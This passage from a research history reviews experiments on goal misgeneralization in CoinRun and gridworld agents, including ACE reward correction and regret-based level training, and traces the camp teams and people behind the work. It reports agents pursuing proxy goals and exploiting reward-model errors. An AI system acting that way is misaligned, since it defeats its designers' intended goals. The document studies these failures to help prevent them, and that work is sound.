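If preferences for colour or shape depend on how the objects are drawn, neither the 89 percent result nor Brown and Young's apparently contradictory finding that shape mattered more than colour in their mazes is a general rule about what networks prefer. Brown and Young also report that training history matters. When they trained agents to reach one object and then retrained them to reach another, the agents kept some preference for features of the first object, even features that the second lacked. Features that the two objects shared became more attractive and hindered the agents from learning to value new ones. Brown and Young trained each agent with only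 one seed, so they can't say how much any single agent's preferences were due to chance.

### Asking a person which reward is right

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal without rewarding it on levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, ACE, is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, so they describe it only in outline.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, heading mainly right, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the correct reward function. The agent then trained on it for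 100,000 more steps. A "prudent" version involved no human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with moved coins. Their baseline moved right at every step, sometimes jumping.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
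| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with a human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The more than fourfold improvement they report is in the margin over the baseline. The ACE agent collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent and still missed more than a quarter of them. The change is clearer in the agents' behaviour than in their scores. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

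The baseline can't avoid monsters or pits, so the standard agent might beat it just by surviving longer, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. It might also be slightly drawn to the coin. A skilled agent facing an invisible coin would have been a better comparison. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ a good deal from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

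*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), which measured how well random actions do on Procgen levels, gives another reason to be careful with raw coin rates. In CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place, random actions scored 3.28 out of 10, reaching the coin in about a third of levels. A briefly trained agent scored 5.72 when it sampled actions in proportion to its policy's probabilities, but only 3.57 when it always took its most probable action, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play. Keshari used the easy levels and trained for only 8 million steps, so the effect may be much smaller in agents trained for 200 million. Still, a test for goal misgeneralization has to establish that the agent has kept its skills, and the way the agent picks its actions can affect that result.

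ACE is itself a form of reward learning, since a person picks the better of two images and the agent then trains on a learned reward. This brings back the risk that the agent will exploit errors in the reward model, as Tien and colleagues saw with their robots. The person's choice also helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates. CoinRun with a moved coin has two obvious candidates, and it's unclear how well ACE would work in a task with many.

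### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead kept the true reward and changed which levels the agent trains on. In distinguishing levels, the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, the margin by which training stops short of the best average.

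Their first theorem also covers the agent's use after training. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels the agent meets in use, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C of the true reward on each distinguishing level, then training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than βC of the true reward on average in use. If α is 0.001, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, the average loss is at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.72 in use.

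The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible return there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true goal. In training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret on any level where that costs it the coin. The rarity of such levels no longer protects it, because the adversary can pick them again and again.

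The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of levels.

Because the adversary maximises regret, it gains nothing by choosing a level where the coin is out of reach. Every policy earns zero reward there, so regret is also zero. An adversary that minimised reward could keep choosing that level, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

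The guarantee depends on the demanding assumptions that the adversary can find or build distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. If the adversary finds levels that are close to the worst but not the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The guarantee can also weaken if the agent can't see everything relevant about its level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and they encoded the dish six times in the agent's input to make the agent more likely to pursue it as a proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

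With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the mix in the corner and keys-and-chests games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun would not have been enough in the corner and keys-and-chests games.

The regret-based methods usually worked with a smaller share of distinguishing levels. One of them, PLR⊥, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. Another, ACCEL, also creates new levels by slightly editing stored ones. In the corner game, every version worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked in all three games at every share above zero when a graph algorithm supplied the exact best return for each level.

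Such an algorithm is rarely available. The practical substitute is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the highest return it has ever achieved on that level. In keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return on them by chance. The regret estimate was therefore too low, and the adversary failed to favour those levels.

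A method that only replays levels cannot find distinguishing levels if training contains none, as in ordinary CoinRun. The edits in the main experiments did not help, because they changed the walls and the mouse's starting position but never moved the cheese. After Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the cheese's position editable, edits could create distinguishing levels, and ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the initial share of such levels was zero.

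## What the records show about the two teams and the camp

The two teams trained agents on CoinRun at the same camp, a year apart, and one person, Max Chiswick, helped with both projects. Beyond these connections, there is little evidence that the 2022 paper grew out of the 2020 project.

### The camp in 2020 and 2021

AI Safety Camp, started by Linda Linsefors, first ran in 2018. It puts newcomers to the field into small teams to try out a research idea, and its organisers call it primarily a "learning-by-doing" programme. The first eight editions had 74 teams and 251 participants, according to *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects.

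Makiievskyi and colleagues took part in the fourth camp, in 2020. Teams normally worked together online and then met in person for ten days of intensive work, but that year the pandemic forced the organisers to move everything online at short notice. In a later appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organiser Remmelt Ellen called the third and fourth camps the lowest in quality and said that both ran on very little money. Chris Leong, who attended in 2020, remembered the camp more warmly in a comment on the appeal, and valued the chance to debate AI safety with knowledgeable peers. In 2021 two funders gave the camp a total of $120,000, and the fifth camp ran online for four months with six teams.

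These circumstances may help explain why one project ended in a blog post and the other in a conference paper, but the difficulties that Makiievskyi and colleagues describe are technical. Partway through, they realised the project would be long and stopped to build better tools for running experiments and plotting results. They also wondered whether they should have started with an older reward-learning method instead of T-REX.

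The team at the fifth camp consisted of Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. They called their subject "objective robustness failures", the earlier name for goal misgeneralization. Lee Sharkey, later a co-author, was on another team at that camp.

Some of the published paper dates from after the camp. David Krueger joined once the first version was public. He proposed both the definition that compares agents with devices and the maze experiment in which the cheese appears in larger and larger regions. Laurent Orseau, who joined later still, ran the gridworld test of the definition but missed the conference's deadline for naming authors.

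### Max Chiswick's roles

A year after the 2020 project, Chiswick helped organise the camp and was a member of one of its teams. Langosco and colleagues thank Chiswick twice, once for helping to adapt the code that trained their agents and once, along with four other organisers, for bringing the authors together.

The help with code probably drew on practical experience rather than code left over from the 2020 project. Makiievskyi's team had combined OpenAI's Baselines, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, with the published code for Procgen and T-REX. Langosco and colleagues started from a different codebase for training agents on Procgen, which a programmer named Lee had released in 2020. Someone who had already spent months training agents on these games would have been useful with either codebase.

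Chiswick's team at the fifth camp also included Sharkey, Daniel Braun and Joe Kwon. To see what happens inside a CoinRun agent's network, they adapted a technique called feature visualisation. With an image classifier, a researcher picks a neuron and has a program gradually adjust an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. To calculate which adjustments help, the program needs a chain of differentiable steps from the image to the neuron.

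With a game-playing agent, that chain includes the game, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. The game's code is not differentiable, so the team trained a neural network to imitate CoinRun and connected the agent to it. They could then search for stretches of simulated play that raised or lowered the agent's prediction of future reward, or its tendency to take a particular action.

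The early results were promising, although the simulated images needed better resolution. The team found that single neurons encoded different features in different contexts, so they looked at patterns across many neurons instead. They also hoped to use the simulator to train an agent out of a chosen behaviour.

If the 2020 project influenced the later research, it most plausibly did so through Chiswick and Sharkey. Langosco and colleagues credit Sharkey with suggesting Procgen and conceiving the CoinRun demonstration. Sharkey spent the fifth camp studying CoinRun agents alongside Chiswick, who had used the game the year before and could have recommended it. There is no record of such a conversation, though, and Sharkey had other ways to come across CoinRun. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of how a CoinRun agent's network processes what it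 sees. The 2022 paper cites that study when explaining how to read the maps of important pixels that Sharkey made for the paper.

Adam Gleave, an outside adviser, also helped both teams. He sent EPIC to the first team and commented on drafts of the second team's paper. This connection is not evidence that one project led to the other.

### Where the 2022 paper's ideas came from

In their contribution statement, Langosco and colleagues write that Koch and Langosco independently proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization. Neither had been on the 2020 team. They also say that their experiment with cheese in a fixed corner of a maze implements an idea from Evan Hubinger's 2020 forum post, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*, and that their keys-and-chests game comes from Matthew Barnett's *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*, which appeared in 2019, before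 the fourth camp began.

The paper's reference list does not include the 2020 project. The list includes several informal posts besides Hubinger's and Barnett's, so the project wasn't left out for being a blog post. More likely, the authors didn't draw on it or didn't think it close enough to their subject to mention. Someone could still have passed on a useful suggestion in conversation.

The two teams' reading also differed. Makiievskyi and colleagues name as their main papers two on learning rewards from human preferences, the T-REX paper and the Procgen paper. Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper cites only two of these four, and T-REX is not one of them. It cites the Procgen paper, as any user of the games would, and a 2018 study of reward learning in Atari, which it uses to support the point that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly.

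Langosco and colleagues did draw on a discussion about the goals that training produces, and they trace public versions of it back to at least 2016. They credit two 2019 works, *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger and colleagues and a post by Vladimir Mikulik, with perhaps the first explicit distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization. Hubinger and Rohin Shah advised the project, and Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralization".

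Much of that discussion concerned mesa-optimization, in which a trained network learns to search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from goal misgeneralization. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without running such a search, and they don't claim that their CoinRun agent runs one.

The 2020 team started from a different problem than the later team. The alignment discussion in Makiievskyi and colleagues' draft covers how hard it is to write down a reward and how an agent may exploit a bad one. They don't ask whether an agent trained on a good reward could learn the wrong goal, which is the question the later team answered. This difference is better evidence than the missing citation that the later work didn't come directly from the 2020 project.

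The two teams could also have chosen CoinRun independently, since safety researchers had used the game before both camps. In 2019, Zachary Kenton and colleagues published *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, which examined whether agents trained on a limited number of levels would avoid catastrophes on new ones. They found that agents could fail dangerously on new levels even after performing perfectly in training. Combining several networks made agents safer in a gridworld. In CoinRun, it did not significantly reduce catastrophes, but disagreement between the networks helped predict them a few steps ahead. The researchers did not change where the coin was. Kenton later co-wrote the DeepMind paper that repeated the moved-coin experiment.

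### Makiievskyi's own part

It isn't possible to tell which parts of the 2020 project were Makiievskyi's, because Makiievskyi and colleagues write "we" throughout and don't say who did what. The three names are in alphabetical order by first name (Anton, Liang, Max), so the order isn't evidence that Makiievskyi, who is listed first, led the team. The finished post is on Chiswick's Medium blog, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

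The sources consulted contain no statement by Makiievskyi alone about the project or about AI alignment. Manifund lists donations from an Anton Makiievskyi of $2,600, $20,000 and $40,000 to the tenth, eleventh and twelfth editions of the camp. The $20,000 donation was nearly half of the $45,115 that the eleventh edition raised on the site. The same donor gave $150,000 to a film that Connor Axiotes describes in *'Making God'* as a documentary for the public on AI risks, and asked there how much more money the film needed. The name and the interest in the camp suggest that the donor is the member of the 2020 team, but nothing on the donor's profile confirms it.

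### The projects among the camp's outputs

The camp keeps a public spreadsheet of its teams' papers, posts and software, with a request for people to add more. The 2020 project's only entry is the blog post. A single post was an ordinary result for the fourth camp, judging by its other entries, which are also blog posts. Two are by a team that studied what it means for a system to be directed towards a goal, one reports a survey on scenarios in which AI threatens human existence, and one describes an attempt to extract human preferences from trained agents.

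The 2021 team has three entries: a paper, a pair of posts counted as one entry, and a video. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The posts cover the experiments and their terminology. The video is about the team's findings, but was produced by someone outside the team, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

Counts from the spreadsheet mean little. Its entries for the fifth camp omit the project Chiswick and Sharkey worked on together. It lists the survey of risk scenarios under the fourth camp, but one of the people who ran the survey recalls meeting the others and doing the work at the third. The entries also don't show how much the camp contributed to the work or whether anyone used it. According to a note beside the posts on goal-directedness, Ellen thought Adam Shimi, one of their authors, would probably have written about as many without the camp.

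The closest thing to an outside assessment is one the camp commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. That would be cheap, but Arb was not entirely independent, since Ellen lists it among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. The estimate counts people entering the field, so it can't be used to judge either team's research.

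Sceptics have looked at the papers instead. One commenter on an earlier appeal noted that all but two of the papers then listed were from 2021 or before, and that neither of the later two had appeared at a top conference. The organisers replied that they don't steer participants towards highly selective venues. The 2022 paper was therefore an unusual success for the camp, and Ellen lists it first among the papers in the appeal for the eleventh edition. Treating it as typical of a team's output would make the 2020 project look worse than it was.

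### How the camp has changed

Under the camp's newer format, a research lead proposes a project and interviews applicants. The organisers had found it hard to judge from general applications whether someone had the skills for a particular project, and they wanted a programme that could grow without competing for established researchers' time. The tenth edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects, according to Ellen.

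The subjects of the camp's projects have also changed. The spreadsheet's entries for the ninth camp include methods for protecting language models against harmful retraining and a post on whether messages from constituents influence members of the US Congress. The camp now also hosts projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Ellen counted about five of these in each of 2024 and 2025, compared with roughly five times as many other projects.

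The camp's openness to different kinds of project has drawn criticism. Leong, who returned to lead a project, wanted the camp to filter proposals more, because newcomers may not yet be able to judge which research is worth doing. Linsefors answered that every project already needed a sensible account of how it would help. In early 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* announced plans to examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously during the application process. Such a check might have helped the 2020 team, who began to doubt T-REX only after building their own experiments on it.
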